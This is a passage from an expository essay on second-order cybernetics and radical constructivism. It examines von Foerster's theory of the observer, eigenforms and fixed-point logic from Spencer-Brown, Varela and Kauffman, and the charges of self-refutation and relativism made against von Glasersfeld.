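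He admitted, however, that he was presenting the principle "in its most brutal form". Working scientists usually ask only that competent observers reach the same result or can explain why they differ. The two thermometers in the cup met this standard. Their raw readings were five degrees apart and agreed only after the experimenter accounted for each instrument's properties. Von Foerster's definition would count this correction as a breach of objectivity, although it is a normal way of achieving it.

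Glanville's favourite comparison for the step from first-order to second-order cybernetics is the step from Newton to Einstein, whose theory includes the observer through a frame of reference. But relativity also gives rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and some quantities, such as the speed of light in a vacuum, are the same for all observers. Glanville himself allows that second-order cybernetics may reconsider objectivity rather than abandon it.

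Von Foerster's best remaining point is about the blind spot. People do not see a dark patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so "we do not see that we do not see". Observers who share a defect will agree with one another, like thermometers from a badly marked batch, and their agreement will hide the error. This is a good reason to ask his question, "What are the properties of an observer?" Yet anyone can find the blind spot by closing one eye, staring at a cross on a page and moving the page until a nearby dot disappears. Ordinary experiments like this can reveal some of an observer's limits, but they cannot guarantee that none remain.

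### Krippendorff's four turns

Krippendorff thinks von Foerster's question is too narrow because it concerns a lone observer. He describes four "reflexive turns", which are ways for cyberneticians to include themselves in the circularities of their own theories and designs.

Von Foerster's second-order cybernetics belongs to the turn towards cognitive autonomy. It starts from the idea that a nervous system responds to the world only in its own terms, and asks observers to attend to their own observing. Krippendorff objects that this approach explains too much by individual cognition, treats people as seekers of understanding rather than as engineers or citizens, and uses language only to describe. His example is autopoiesis, the theory of Maturana and Francisco Varela that living things continuously produce themselves. When the theory appeared in the 1970s, it changed only how theorists understood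 living things, not the living things themselves.

Another approach replaces the observer with a participant, who may use things, design them or talk with other people. What participants can learn depends on their role. To learn about a device with twenty on-off switches by trying every setting, a user would have to test 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about twelve days at one per second, whereas the designer can consult the wiring diagram. People in a conversation regulate one another without outside management, and each can ask the others to explain themselves.

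Krippendorff also describes a turn towards discourse, which he defines as "systematically constrained conversation". Physicists, for instance, decide who counts as a physicist and which theories are acceptable, and they describe a universe that does not understand how they investigate it. They can notice their own part in this by looking at physics from another discourse. The remaining turn, which he finds in Mead's talk, makes cybernetics answerable for its effects on society.

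His complaint fits the 1979 address fairly well. Von Foerster called the central problems of the day societal, and in his corollary every speaker has a listener. But his society consists of observers who exchange descriptions, and he is interested even in the judges mainly for what their list would reveal about them. Krippendorff goes too far in the other direction when he says that observing a social system from outside "precludes access to what constitutes" it. A demographer who has never attended a meeting can see from a membership list that a society is ageing, perhaps before its members do. Leydesdorff asks under what conditions an analyst can add to the participants' knowledge, and the answer can differ from case to case.

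### Meta-control

Some recent computing papers use "second-order cybernetics" in a different sense, to mean a controller that adjusts another controller. "Meta-control" is a clearer name for this. Suppose a heating and cooling unit changes a room's temperature at each step by 1.5 times the gap between the current temperature and the target. With a target of 20 degrees, it takes the room from 16 to 22. A second device halves the multiplier whenever the temperature crosses the target, so the next readings are 20.5 and 20.1. One feedback loop now adjusts another, but the description still omits the engineer who wrote the halving rule and whoever chose 20 degrees.

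Glanville would add that an observer assigns the roles of "controller" and "controlled", since the heater switches the sensor just as the sensor switches the heater. The causation is circular, but the observer is not entirely free to assign the roles, because turning the dial changes the temperature of the room but warming the room does not turn the dial.

In *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) correctly explain that second-order cybernetics includes the observer in the system. They then give the example of a neural network, a program in which a training procedure adjusts internal numbers, or weights, to reduce errors. This is meta-control at most, because the example omits the people who choose the data and the measure of error.

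The same paper defines a minimal observer as a system that senses, updates an internal state and acts on its surroundings in a closed loop, and it counts a thermostat as one. By that definition, the engineers who studied thermostats in the 1940s were already studying observing systems, so the distinction between first-order and second-order cybernetics disappears. *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management* (Wu and Or, 2025) also links two feedback loops in a three-layer design to second-order cybernetics. Whether such a design includes its observers depends on whether the description covers the people who set its goals and boundaries, not on the number of loops.

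Von Foerster's own wording makes the confusion easy. Krippendorff gives the full title of the 1974 book as *Cybernetics of Cybernetics or the Control of Control and the Communication of Communication*. "Control of control" accurately describes the device that halves the multiplier. The subtitle replaces "cybernetics" with Wiener's definition of it as control and communication, but this changes the meaning. Cybernetics is a study, so a study of it has to deal with the people who carry it out, whereas control is a process that a second process can control without anyone describing either.

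## Recursion and fixed points as a theory of the observer

Von Foerster named two pillars of a theory of the observer in the same 1979 address in which he asked about the properties of an observer, and he said they had already been worked out. One was a calculus of infinite recursions, which deals with repeatedly applying an operation to its own result. The other was a calculus of self-reference, which deals with expressions that contain themselves. Both are used to find fixed points, values that an operation returns unchanged.

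### Dividing by two and adding one

Von Foerster set out the first calculus in *Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors*, a talk he gave in Geneva in 1976 for the eightieth birthday of Jean Piaget, the psychologist who studied how children come to understand objects. His simplest example is the instruction "divide by two and add one". Repeated from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Repeated from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The results approach 2 from any starting number, and applying the instruction to 2 gives 2.

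This happens because each step halves the distance from 2. The thermostat likewise halved its distance from 20 degrees at each step, and with a target of 2 its formula is the same as von Foerster's, since x + ½(2 − x) = x/2 + 1. His fixed point is what Ashby called an equilibrium, so the arithmetic alone does not distinguish an observer from a thermostat.

Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, from the German *eigen*, "own". Functions as well as numbers can be fixed points, since differentiating eˣ returns eˣ, and he thought a behaviour could be one too.

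He then replaced the numbers with what a creature observes. Its sensations depend on its movements and its movements depend on its sensations, so each sensation depends, by way of a movement, on an earlier one. He wrote "obs" for everything observed and "COORD" for the coordinating operation that turns one round of observations into the next:

obs₁ = COORD(obs₀), obs₂ = COORD(obs₁), and so on.

If the process settles, the final value satisfies obs = COORD(obs) and no longer depends on the first observation, just as the earlier result did not depend on the starting values 10 and 1. He argued that what we call an object is this final value, a token for a stable behaviour.

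Suppose a woman feels an object in a coat pocket and at first takes it for a coin. She turns it over, finds teeth along one edge and decides it is a key. She keeps turning it and still concludes that it is a key. On von Foerster's account, "key" is her name for the point at which further handling stops changing the result.

### The pocket as well as the hand

The same finger movements would have settled on "coin" if the pocket had held one, so the result depends on the pocket's contents as well as the hand. Piaget's original scheme had separate terms for the coordination of the subject's actions and the coordination between objects. Von Foerster merged them into COORD, admitting that this lost some "relational fine structure", and later concluded that objects appear to "reside exclusively in the subject's own experience". But he had already moved the object's contribution into an operation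 he credited to the subject, so the conclusion comes partly from his notation. We can separate the two contributions again by writing the operation as x/2 + c, where the halving represents what the hand does and c represents what is in the pocket. With c = 1 the process settles at 2, and with c = 3 at 6.

The mathematician Louis Kauffman, who has done most to develop these ideas, is more careful. In *Eigenform – An Introduction*, he says that treating objects as tokens is "not to deny an underlying reality" from which they come.

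Von Foerster answered the charge of subjectivity by bringing in a second person. Objects become objective, he said, when one subject assumes the existence of another like himself, who makes the same assumption. Kauffman's *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics* (2011) adds that there is no solipsism to the extent that people share their operators. But people can agree without sharing them. Someone who repeatedly divides by four and adds 1.5 also ends at 2. This makes agreement easier, but it contradicts von Foerster's claim that an eigenvalue and its operator each imply the other, because an onlooker who sees two people settle on 2 cannot tell which rule either of them is following.

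Other general claims in the 1976 talk hold for some operations and fail for others. Von Foerster said that eigenvalues are always discrete, which would explain why we experience separate objects. He reasoned that after a slight nudge the process either returns to the same eigenvalue or moves to another. This is true of x/2 + 1. But the operation that removes a minus sign leaves every positive number unchanged, so 3, 3.1 and every number between them are fixed points. Doubling has a single fixed point, 0, and repeated doubling makes any nudge away from it grow without limit.

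According to a theorem Stefan Banach published in 1922, an operation on the real numbers has exactly one fixed point if it always brings any two values closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Repeating the operation then leads to that point from any starting value. Halving meets this condition, but von Foerster gives no reason to think that a person's handling of things does.

For his second example, e raised to the power cos x, he listed three eigenvalues, but only one of them, about 1.303, is a fixed point, and it is unstable. When the operation is repeated on a calculator set to radians, the results move away from it and end up alternating between 0.464 and 2.445. An observer who looked only at every second result would see a constant value and might well call it an object.

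Von Foerster also tried to explain why "breaking pieces of chalk produces pieces of chalk". He proved that coordinating a whole gives the same result as coordinating its parts and then combining them, provided that the whole is itself an eigenvalue. The proof is correct, but this condition assumes what he was trying to explain, that broken chalk is still chalk. Combining eigenvalues does not always produce another eigenvalue. For example, "divide by two and add one" leaves 2 unchanged but turns 4, the sum of two 2s, into 3.

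### A sentence that counts its own letters

The talk ends with a puzzle, which is to fill the gap in "This sentence has … letters" so that the sentence is true. One method is to write in any number, count the letters, replace the number with the count, and repeat until the sentence is true. If we begin with "ten", the sentence has 25 letters. With "twenty-five" it has 32, and with "thirty-two" it has 31. "This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true. If we begin with "twelve", we get 28 and then 33, and "This sentence has thirty-three letters" is also true. Here the starting number determines which answer we reach.

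A small change in wording can change how many numbers make a sentence about its own length true. "This sentence consists of … letters" is true only with "thirty-nine", while no number makes "This sentence is composed of … letters" true. If we write "forty-one", we count 39 letters, and if we write "thirty-nine", we count 41, so the corrections alternate forever. Adding 1 to a number also has no fixed point among the ordinary numbers, but repeating it gives ever larger results.

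A self-referring sentence can thus behave like an equation, with several solutions, one, or none.

### Russell's ban and Spencer-Brown's re-entry

Russell had good reason to distrust self-reference. In 1901 he found that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. His theory of types, published in 1908, avoids this contradiction by arranging sets and statements in levels. A set may contain only members from lower levels, and a statement about a collection of statements must be on a higher level than all of them. "This sentence is false" is then not allowed, because it would have to be on a higher level than itself. However, a ban on all self-reference would also rule out harmless sentences such as "This sentence has thirty-one letters", which is true.

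The liar sentence looks less mysterious as an operation on truth values. Assuming that it has either value implies that it has the other. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the operation is 1 − x, and repeating it from 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. If we allow fractions, ½ is a fixed point, but starting from 0.3 gives 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on. Solving an equation can therefore find a fixed point that repeating the operation does not reach.

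George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969) builds logic from a single sign, a mark that stands for a boundary and is written here as (). Mingers (1995), in *Mathematics and models for autopoiesis*, calls the book "a very unusual and contentious work". The mark follows two laws. The law of calling is that naming the marked side twice is the same as naming it once, so ()() = (). The law of crossing is that crossing the boundary and returning is the same as not crossing it, so (()) equals a blank. Mathematicians still build on these laws, as *The Q-Calculus* (2026) does with the four-part numbers called quaternions. We can read () as true, a blank as false, brackets around an expression as "not", and two expressions side by side as "or". Every finite expression then reduces to true or false. For example, (()()) becomes (()), which becomes a blank.

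Spencer-Brown then let an expression re-enter itself, as in f = (f). If f is marked, the right-hand side is blank, and if f is blank, the right-hand side is marked. Neither value solves the equation, just as neither true nor false fits the liar sentence. Spencer-Brown read this alternation as an oscillation in time and compared the missing solution to the square root of −1. The comparison is close because the operation −1/x also alternates, turning 2 into −½ and −½ back into 2, and no real number satisfies x = −1/x. Mathematicians solved that equation by adding a new number, i, and Spencer-Brown suggested that logic could have imaginary values too.

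### Varela's third value

Varela carried out this suggestion in *A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975). He could not simply add f = (f) to Spencer-Brown's rules, because that would make them inconsistent. In ordinary logic "p or not p" is always true. If p is the same as not-p, then "p or not p" is just p, so p is true. But then not-p is false, and true equals false.

His solution was a third value, "autonomous", which equals its own negation. The rules appear in Varela (1979), *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and autonomous otherwise. "p or not p" is therefore autonomous when p is the liar sentence, which blocks the derivation. Varela lists among his theorems that an expression has exactly one value once its variables have values, and that his axioms are enough to derive every equation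 that always holds. These results show, as Russell's critics needed to, that a formal system can admit a self-denying sentence without collapsing into contradiction.

They show much less about observers. Varela noted that his truth tables are identical to those the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene's third value meant "undefined", and the tables give no reason to prefer "autonomous" to that reading. The two systems do differ in their rules of derivation. Varela admitted that his third value deals with self-reference only "in a very loose way". In one of his examples, a sentence that merely states that another sentence is self-referential also comes out as autonomous, which he found "highly unpalatable".

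The liar paradox also has a stronger form, "This sentence is not true", where "not true" covers both false and autonomous. If the sentence is autonomous, it is not true. But that is what it says, so it is true after all. Varela's calculus remains consistent partly because no combination of its "not" and "or" can express this sentence.

Kaehr (1990), in *Kalküle für Selbstreferentialität oder Selbstreferentielle Kalküle*, raised a different objection, that a calculus for self-reference is not yet a self-referential calculus. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a theory of the observer. The expression f contains itself, but it does not include Varela, who chose the values and wrote the rules. Ashby's lettered pairs omit the experimenter in much the same way.

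### Kauffman's eigenforms

Kauffman coined the word "eigenform" for von Foerster's eigenvalues in their most general sense. *Autopoiesis and Eigenform* (Kauffman, 2023) defines an eigenform G of a transformation T by the equation TG = G, where the equals sign means that an observer cannot tell the two sides apart. Whether a form is fixed therefore depends partly on the observer. Someone who rounds to the nearest tenth sees the sequence from 10 reach 2.0 on the eighth step, while someone who rounds to whole numbers sees it reach 2 on the fifth. Small differences can still add up, as when a candle that looks the same from one second to the next burns out by midnight. Kauffman allows for this, saying that some steps may change a form and others may destroy it.

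He also shows how to produce a fixed point without any infinite repetition, using a trick from the logicians Alonzo Church and Haskell Curry. Let F be any operation. Define G as the instruction "write the input twice and apply F to the result", so that Gx = F(xx). Now give G itself as the input:

GG = F(GG).

GG is therefore a fixed point of F, whatever F is. Kauffman's *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) says that anyone who isn't shocked by this "has not seen the story to its roots". The construction needs what he calls a reflexive domain, where everything can operate on everything, including itself. According to the abstract of *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, Kauffman can use such a domain to construct the autonomous states that Varela had to assume as axioms.

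But when F is "add 1", the trick gives GG = 1 + GG, which no ordinary number satisfies. A computer programmed to replace GG with 1 + GG would keep writing 1 + 1 + 1 until somebody stopped it. Kauffman points out that the equation has a solution if we extend the number system with infinite numbers, as Georg Cantor did. The mathematics is good, but von Foerster needed something that stays stable when a person handles it, and the trick guarantees only an expression that can be rewritten in terms of itself. In the abstract of his talk *Eigenform*, Kauffman calls it "enlightening and frustrating" that at the abstract level every recursion has a fixed point. The frustration is justified, because if every operation has a fixed point, calling an object one rules nothing out.

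His recent work has moved away from this problem. *Primes Between Squares* (Flagg, Kauffman and Sahoo, 2025) returns to *Laws of Form*, but to its appendix on prime numbers. Others still use the idea, as in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), which treats an observer's recognition of a lasting entity as the detection of an eigenform.

In February 2026 a contributor called fosco wrote in the forum thread *Autopoiesis, eigenforms, and terminal coalgebras* that Kauffman's 2023 paper "sounds very naive to a mathematician" and that it ignored category theory, where exact versions of its ideas already existed. This is one reader's informal opinion, and the replies suggested related work without examining the paper. The complaint is also unfair to Kauffman's work as a whole, since his earlier *EigenForm* discusses a theorem by William Lawvere that is central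 to that literature. The 2023 paper also makes modest claims. Kauffman leaves its infinite limits informal and offers its models of living cells as "formal analogs" rather than as biology.

### Theorems, analogies and a possible test

Lawvere proved, roughly, that if the members of a collection can represent every way of assigning values to those members, then every operation on the values has a fixed point. "Not" has no fixed point among true and false, so no collection's members can represent all of their own true-or-false properties. Russell's paradox is a special case of this limit on complete self-description.

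A theory of the observer would need an argument in the other direction, from stable objects to a system that represents itself. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) warns that "having fixed points means being self-representing" is not the statement of a theorem until someone specifies which larger structures and maps are allowed. Varela and Jorge Soto-Andrade proved a result of this kind for a particular class of ordered sets. Their result does not show that everyday systems with fixed points represent themselves. A thermostat, for example, has a fixed point at 20 degrees but no representation of itself.

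Some uses of the mathematics are only analogies. In *The Multiple Faces of Reflexive Research Designs*, Müller (2015) uses Spencer-Brown's re-entry to create new fields of study by turning any X into X(X), so that economics becomes the "economics of economics". An economist could study the market for economists, and the study might be worthwhile, but she would have no equation to solve and could not predict her findings from Spencer-Brown's laws or Varela's theorems.

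To predict something about a real observer, a researcher would have to measure the operation. Suppose a psychologist asks a man to look at a line and redraw it from memory. Shown 16 centimetres, he draws 15, and shown 8, he draws 9. If his errors follow a straight line, the rule is

x′ = 0.75x + 3,

which has its fixed point at 12. The psychologist can now predict that if she keeps handing his own drawings back to him, they will approach 12 centimetres from any starting length. If they settle at 10, her rule was wrong. The prediction depends on the numbers 0.75 and 3, which she got from the man. Von Foerster never proposed a way to measure COORD in a person, and his equation would fit a man who settled at 10 just as well as one who settled at 12.

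## Radical constructivism and the charge of relativism

Von Foerster's conclusion that objects reside only in a subject's experience leaves open what it would mean to know something about them, or to be wrong. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a psychologist who had worked in Italy for some fifteen years with Silvio Ceccato on how the mind forms concepts, answered with what he called radical constructivism. Riegler and Quale, in *Can Radical Constructivism Become a Mainstream Endeavor?*, date it to 1974 and state it in two propositions: people actively build their knowledge rather than passively receiving it, and this building serves to organise their own experience, not to discover a reality independent of them. Nearly all self-described constructivists accept the first proposition, but far fewer accept the second, and most of the disputes are about the second.

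### Paint and keys

In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, von Glasersfeld proposed that knowledge fits reality as a key fits a lock. This was meant to replace the usual idea that true knowledge matches reality, as new paint should match the colour already on a wall. A key fits if it opens the lock, and keys of quite different shapes can open the same lock. In his view, the same is true of the knowledge that every scientist, schoolchild and animal uses to deal with the environment.

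He took his reason from the ancient sceptics. An apple looks yellow, smells fragrant and tastes sweet. Someone can check whether it really has these properties by looking again or taking another bite, but each check produces another perception. Nobody can compare a perception with the apple as it was before anyone perceived it, so if knowledge requires such a match, nobody can show that they have any.

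Von Glasersfeld asked only that knowledge be viable, meaning that it stands up to experience and helps people predict events and bring them about or avoid them. Suppose a child has learned that small, round, red things are sweet. She bites into a radish, is shocked by the taste, notices the leaves, and from then on treats round red things with leaves differently. Von Glasersfeld, following Piaget, would say that the radish disturbed her scheme and that she changed it to accommodate a feature she had ignored. Her new rule is more viable than the old one, but it doesn't have to match what radishes are like apart from her experience of them.

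He compared this process to natural selection, in which the environment does nothing but remove the organisms that cannot live in it. In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory* he preferred "viability" to "adaptation" because the older word suggests that the organism actively adjusts itself. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* (1991) he wrote that he had never denied that there is an "ontic world", a world as it is apart from all experience, and claimed only that we cannot know it.

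### How much, but not what

Von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, reached a similar position by considering the nervous system. He told a conference on environmental design that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention", a claim he called outrageous before defending it.

His main premise is that a nerve cell's response encodes how much stimulation it receives at a certain point on the body, but not what the stimulus is. A touch receptor fires slowly under light pressure and rapidly under heavy pressure, and every pulse is the same size. A rod in the retina responds to light, but nothing in its response shows that light was the cause. This is why someone who presses gently on a closed eye in a dark room can see a glow.

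Several cells together can distinguish lights that one cell cannot. Suppose receptor A responds to green light with 0.8 of the light's strength and to red light with 0.4, and receptor B does the reverse. If A's response is 40, the light may be green at strength 50 or red at strength 100. If B's response is 20, the light is green, and if it is 80, the light is red. The comparison can still fail if both receptors respond to yellow light at 0.6, because yellow at strength 100 then produces a response of 60 in each, and so does a mixture of green and red at 50 each. Colour screens use a similar ambiguity to show yellow without a yellow lamp. The brain does compute colour, and different lights can lead to the same result, but the light still restricts what the result can be.

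Von Foerster's own example of computation is a simple network in which each light receptor excites the nerve cell below it with double strength and inhibits the cells on either side with single strength. In uniform light of strength 5, every cell receives 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 and does not fire. If an object shades part of the network, the last cell in the light receives 10 − 5 − 0 = 5 and fires. The network has computed an edge, which no single receptor detects. If the object moves, a different cell fires. The edge therefore depends on both the wiring and the object, and "invention" describes only the wiring's contribution.

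He also cited an experiment in which about 200 people listened to a recording that repeated the word "cogitate". After 50 to 150 repetitions, they abruptly began to hear other words, 758 in total, including "count to ten", "can't you see" and "marmalade". Listeners clearly contribute a great deal to what they hear, but playing them a different word and comparing the lists would be necessary to learn how the recording affects what they hear.

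In another of his cases, patients lose a large part of their visual field to a brain injury without noticing. Weeks later they have trouble controlling an arm or a leg. In clinical tests, doctors find nothing wrong with the motor system but discover the missing vision. After a month or two in a blindfold, the patients learn to rely on signals from their muscles and joints. The loss is like a much larger blind spot, but doctors can detect it, and it affects the patients' movements before they are aware of it.

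Finally, he argued that because we have a hundred million sensory receptors and ten thousand billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes inside us than to changes outside. The division is correct (10¹³ / 10⁸ = 10⁵), and current estimates would make the ratio larger, because the two eyes alone have more than 200 million receptors but the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses. However, counting synapses does not measure receptiveness, because many synapses pass on signals that began at a receptor. Similarly, if a weather station passed the reading from one thermometer through 100,000 relays, each relay would respond only to the one before it, but a cold front would still change them all.

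The figures suggest that a lot of processing lies between a receptor and a perception. Von Foerster went further by rewriting his definition of cognition. He began with "computing a reality", changed this to computing descriptions of a reality, and finished with computations that operate on earlier computations indefinitely. He was pleased that the unknown term "reality" had disappeared from the formula, but his examples still included objects and light sources. The object's contribution later disappeared into COORD in a similar way.

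### The man in the bowler hat

Von Foerster admitted that his argument, when applied to a single organism, amounted to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. To avoid this conclusion, he imagined a gentleman in a bowler hat who insists that he is the sole reality and that everything else exists in his imagination. The gentleman cannot deny that his imaginary world contains figures much like himself. He must concede that they may also insist that they are the sole reality, in which case he may be a figure in their imaginations.

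Von Foerster argued against solipsism using what he called the Principle of Relativity, under which a hypothesis is rejected if it holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together. Inhabitants of Earth and Venus can each consistently claim to live at the centre of the universe until they meet. Solipsism likewise fails as soon as there are two possible solipsists. Neither is then the centre, and he concluded that "Reality = Community".

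He said openly where the choice lies. The principle is not a law of logic, and nobody can prove it true or false, so each person is free to adopt it or reject it. Someone who rejects it remains the centre of a private world. (Von Foerster later made choices of this kind central to his ethics.)

The argument depends more on choice than he acknowledged. The gentleman can agree that the figures in his imagination would claim to be the sole reality, as characters in a dream might, without agreeing that they could be right. Their claims compete with his only if he already allows that they may have minds. The principle is also a poor general rule. If Ann and Bob each claim to hold the only winning ticket in a raffle, they cannot both be right, but one of them may be. It works better as a rule of fairness that forbids claiming a special position one would deny to others in the same situation. Even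 someone who accepts the rule need not accept "Reality = Community", because two people who fully recognise each other can both be wrong about whether the ice on a pond will hold them.

### A theory that applies to itself

In 2010 the journal *Constructivist Foundations* published a special issue on why radical constructivism had not become mainstream. Riegler and Quale, who edited the issue, invited opponents to contribute and asked supporters to comment on several of the opponents' papers. The first objection the editors list is that radical constructivism refutes itself, because if nobody can know how things really are, von Glasersfeld cannot know that knowers really are as he describes them.

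He had anticipated this. He offered radical constructivism as a possible model of knowing, not as a description of reality, and wanted people to judge it by its usefulness. This removes the contradiction, since a person can recommend a tool without calling it true. But it also weakens the claim from "we cannot know the world" to "I find it useful to think that we cannot know the world." The weaker claim allows that someone may know the world, and it gives a realist who finds realism useful no reason to change his mind.

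Constructivists rarely keep to the weaker version. 3:16 AM's *(Radical) Constructivism* observes that the constructivist applies his principles to everyone, so that the realist, too, is "in reality" a constructivist. In *Ist der Konstruktivismus selbstwidersprüchlich?*, Volker Gadenne, a critic who also contributed to the special issue, considers three attempts to escape self-refutation. He finds two unconvincing and one tenable, but thinks the tenable one is a moderate realism that has given up constructivism's central claim. The appeal to usefulness also leads towards realism. Von Glasersfeld pointed to encouraging results in early education, but if those results count in his favour, something happened in the classrooms, and it would be odd to say that believing so is merely useful.

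### Nerve cells as evidence

Von Foerster's argument has a separate difficulty because it relies on rods, synapses and electrodes. He said there is no colour "out there", only electromagnetic waves, but if the environment is our invention, so are the waves. *Shaky Constructions* generalises this objection, holding that a theory of how people construct their world may not describe the construction using things it excludes from that process.

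Constructivists could reply that they borrow the science only to show what it implies. If realists trust neuroscience, and neuroscience shows that perception is computed, then the realists' own evidence counts against them. This argument works against anyone who thinks the senses copy the world unaltered, but not against a realist who accepts that brains compute. A constructivist who then rejected the neuroscience would be giving up the evidence for constructivism.

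Von Glasersfeld was less exposed to this objection because, as he wrote, he had started from the sceptics, whereas Maturana had started from biology. He also criticised the zoologist Konrad Lorenz for inferring from human evolution that space and time are objectively real. His position therefore rests on the argument about the apple. That argument shows that we cannot step outside experience to confirm a belief with certainty, but a belief can be true and well supported without being certain. Suchting (1992), in *Constructivism Deconstructed*, gives the example of the statement that Newton was born on 4 January 1643. The statement is about what happened, whoever reads it, even though the evidence for it could turn out to be mistaken.

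### What a failed key reveals

Von Glasersfeld wrote that the real world becomes apparent only where our constructions break down. But if the world can break them, we seem to know something about it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian made a related point in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), arguing mainly against Nelson Goodman, Hilary Putnam and Richard Rorty. He argued that if our concepts cut the world into things as a cutter shapes biscuits, there must be some dough with properties that the cutting did not give it. Suchting raises the same problem about the self that does the constructing. Either another self constructed it, and so on without end, or at least one constructor is unconstructed. He asks why, in that case, there cannot also be an unconstructed object.

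Von Glasersfeld answered that we can describe a breakdown only in the concepts we used to build what broke down. A bricklayer who works only with bricks needs an arch above every window, and may believe this is a law of the world when it is a fact about bricks. The warning is good, but the bricklayer can learn more by changing his materials. If he uses a steel beam, he no longer needs an arch, which shows that the need came from the bricks. He still has to support the wall above the window whatever he builds with, and a beam that is too thin will bend.

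Fit can also reveal more about the lock than von Glasersfeld allowed when he said that it describes "a capacity of the key, not of the lock". Suppose a key has five cuts, each with six possible depths, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 different keys. The lock is worn and accepts either of two depths at each position, so 32 keys open it. A burglar with one working key knows nothing about the other 31. But if he tries every key and records the results, as Ashby's experimenter did with the black box, he can work out which depths the lock accepts at each position without taking it apart.

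Another burglar might not think in terms of cuts and depths at all. Neither burglar would have a picture of the lock's interior, but they would still agree about which keys open it. Von Glasersfeld relied on the lock, which stands for reality, when he answered the charge of solipsism. In *Knowing in Self-Regulating Organisms (A Constructivist Approach)*, he said that he had replaced the picture-like relation between knowledge and reality with a different one that was "no less specific", and such a relation requires a reality for knowledge to relate to.

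### Two theories that both work

If several keys open the door, viability may give no reason to prefer one over another. Von Glasersfeld accepted this for evolution. A species survives or dies out, and only an observer who introduces further values, such as economy or elegance, can rank the survivors.

This is cruder than it needs to be for theories. He also wrote that people drop or modify a scheme when its rate of failure gets too high, and rates can be compared. One theory may work wherever another does and in other cases too. Suchting mentions the equations of classical physics for converting measurements between moving observers, which Einstein's equations replaced. If a ship moving at half the speed of light fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship, the probe would travel at the full speed of light by the classical rule, but at 0.8 of that speed by Einstein's.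 For a ball thrown along a train, the two rules give practically the same answer. A constructivist can prefer Einstein's rule because it works in both cases, without claiming that it matches reality.

Suchting thought viability was ordinary empiricism renamed, with "adapted" standing for "confirmed" and "perturbation" for "disconfirmation". He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, constructivists can rank theories about as well as empiricists can.

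When theories pass exactly the same tests, neither constructivists nor realists can rank them by evidence, so both have to use simplicity or some other value. A realist can add that at most one of two conflicting theories is true, even if nobody ever finds out which. Von Glasersfeld could not say this about theories of the world itself, but a constructivist who wants better predictions has the same practical reason as a realist to look for a test that would distinguish them.

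### Calling a claim false

Riegler and Quale quote the complaint that radical constructivists have lost the idea of right and wrong answers in science, but radical constructivists can still distinguish the two in simple cases. If an engineer says a footbridge will hold fifty people and it collapses under thirty, her claim is not viable, and she cannot make it viable by saying it is true for her.

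A belief that works for the person who holds it is harder for a constructivist to reject. A landlord might believe that an old boiler is safe. The belief saves him the price of a new one, and he never sleeps in the flat. The boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and his tenant falls ill without knowing why. By the landlord's own goals and experience, his belief stays viable all winter. To call it false, a constructivist has to count the tenant's experience too.

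Von Glasersfeld held that a child constructs other people. Kittens react in ways that teddy bears do not, so she credits them with sight and feeling, and later she credits people with plans, because her expectations keep failing otherwise. Suchting calls this account circular, since the child could hardly treat a kitten as a kind of teddy bear without already having a concept of kittens as different. This objection is too hasty, because a scratch can surprise a child who has no concept of an animal. The account still faces a moral difficulty. If a landlord credits his tenant with experiences because he finds it useful, he might find it more useful not to credit her with any.

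David Johnson, another critic in the 2010 issue, argued that von Glasersfeld refused to make any positive claim about reality, yet became a metaphysical realist by recognising more than one subject. If the tenant exists regardless of what the landlord finds useful, then we know of something beyond our own experience. If she does not, her protection depends on von Foerster's choice, which the landlord is free not to make. Johnson also thought it absurd to ask in a public journal why everybody was not a radical constructivist. The editors replied that publishing can enlarge a scientist's own experience. Their reply does not explain whom a constructivist is addressing when he writes in the journal, though it does explain why he might read it.

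Constructivists have a better answer in von Glasersfeld's remark that knowledge serves prediction. "The boiler is safe" implies that a carbon monoxide alarm in the flat will stay silent, and anyone can check whether it does. If it goes off, the claim has failed for both landlord and tenant. But this test does not depend on the landlord's purposes, so constructivists who rely on it partly give up the idea that viability is relative to each person's goals.

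Dykstra (2010), in *What Can We Learn from the Misunderstandings of Radical Constructivism?*, reasonably suggests that realists examine their assumption that we can know a mind-independent world and consider what would follow if we cannot. Riegler and Quale report that he claimed, in another paper in the issue, that the objections to radical constructivism have meaning only for realists. That cannot be true of all of them. The objection that radical constructivism refutes itself needs only constructivist premises, and von Glasersfeld himself pointed out that survival gives no basis for ranking the survivors.

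### Modest and strong constructivism

The dispute arises partly because several positions share the name "constructivism". *The Contradictions in the Constructivist Discourse* borrows the label "Broad Church" from Michael Matthews, a philosopher of science education, for a movement that extends to ethics, politics and curriculum design. Margaret Boden's paper in the special issue, *Against Constructivism* (2010), distinguishes two of the stronger positions. "Ontic" constructivists deny that there is a mind-independent world, while "radical" constructivists say that if there is such a world, we can know nothing about it. Leslie Steffe, who defended radical constructivism in the same issue, was therefore right to complain about critics who say that it denies reality.

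Modest constructivism claims less than either. It holds that people build their knowledge with particular senses, concepts and purposes, and that the result may be accurate or inaccurate about a world they did not build. The examples of the radish, the worn lock and the computed edge are all compatible with it. Von Glasersfeld called this kind of constructivism "trivial", especially in professionals who treat other people's knowledge as subjective but never doubt their own. A modest constructivist can answer that complaint by doubting her own knowledge too.

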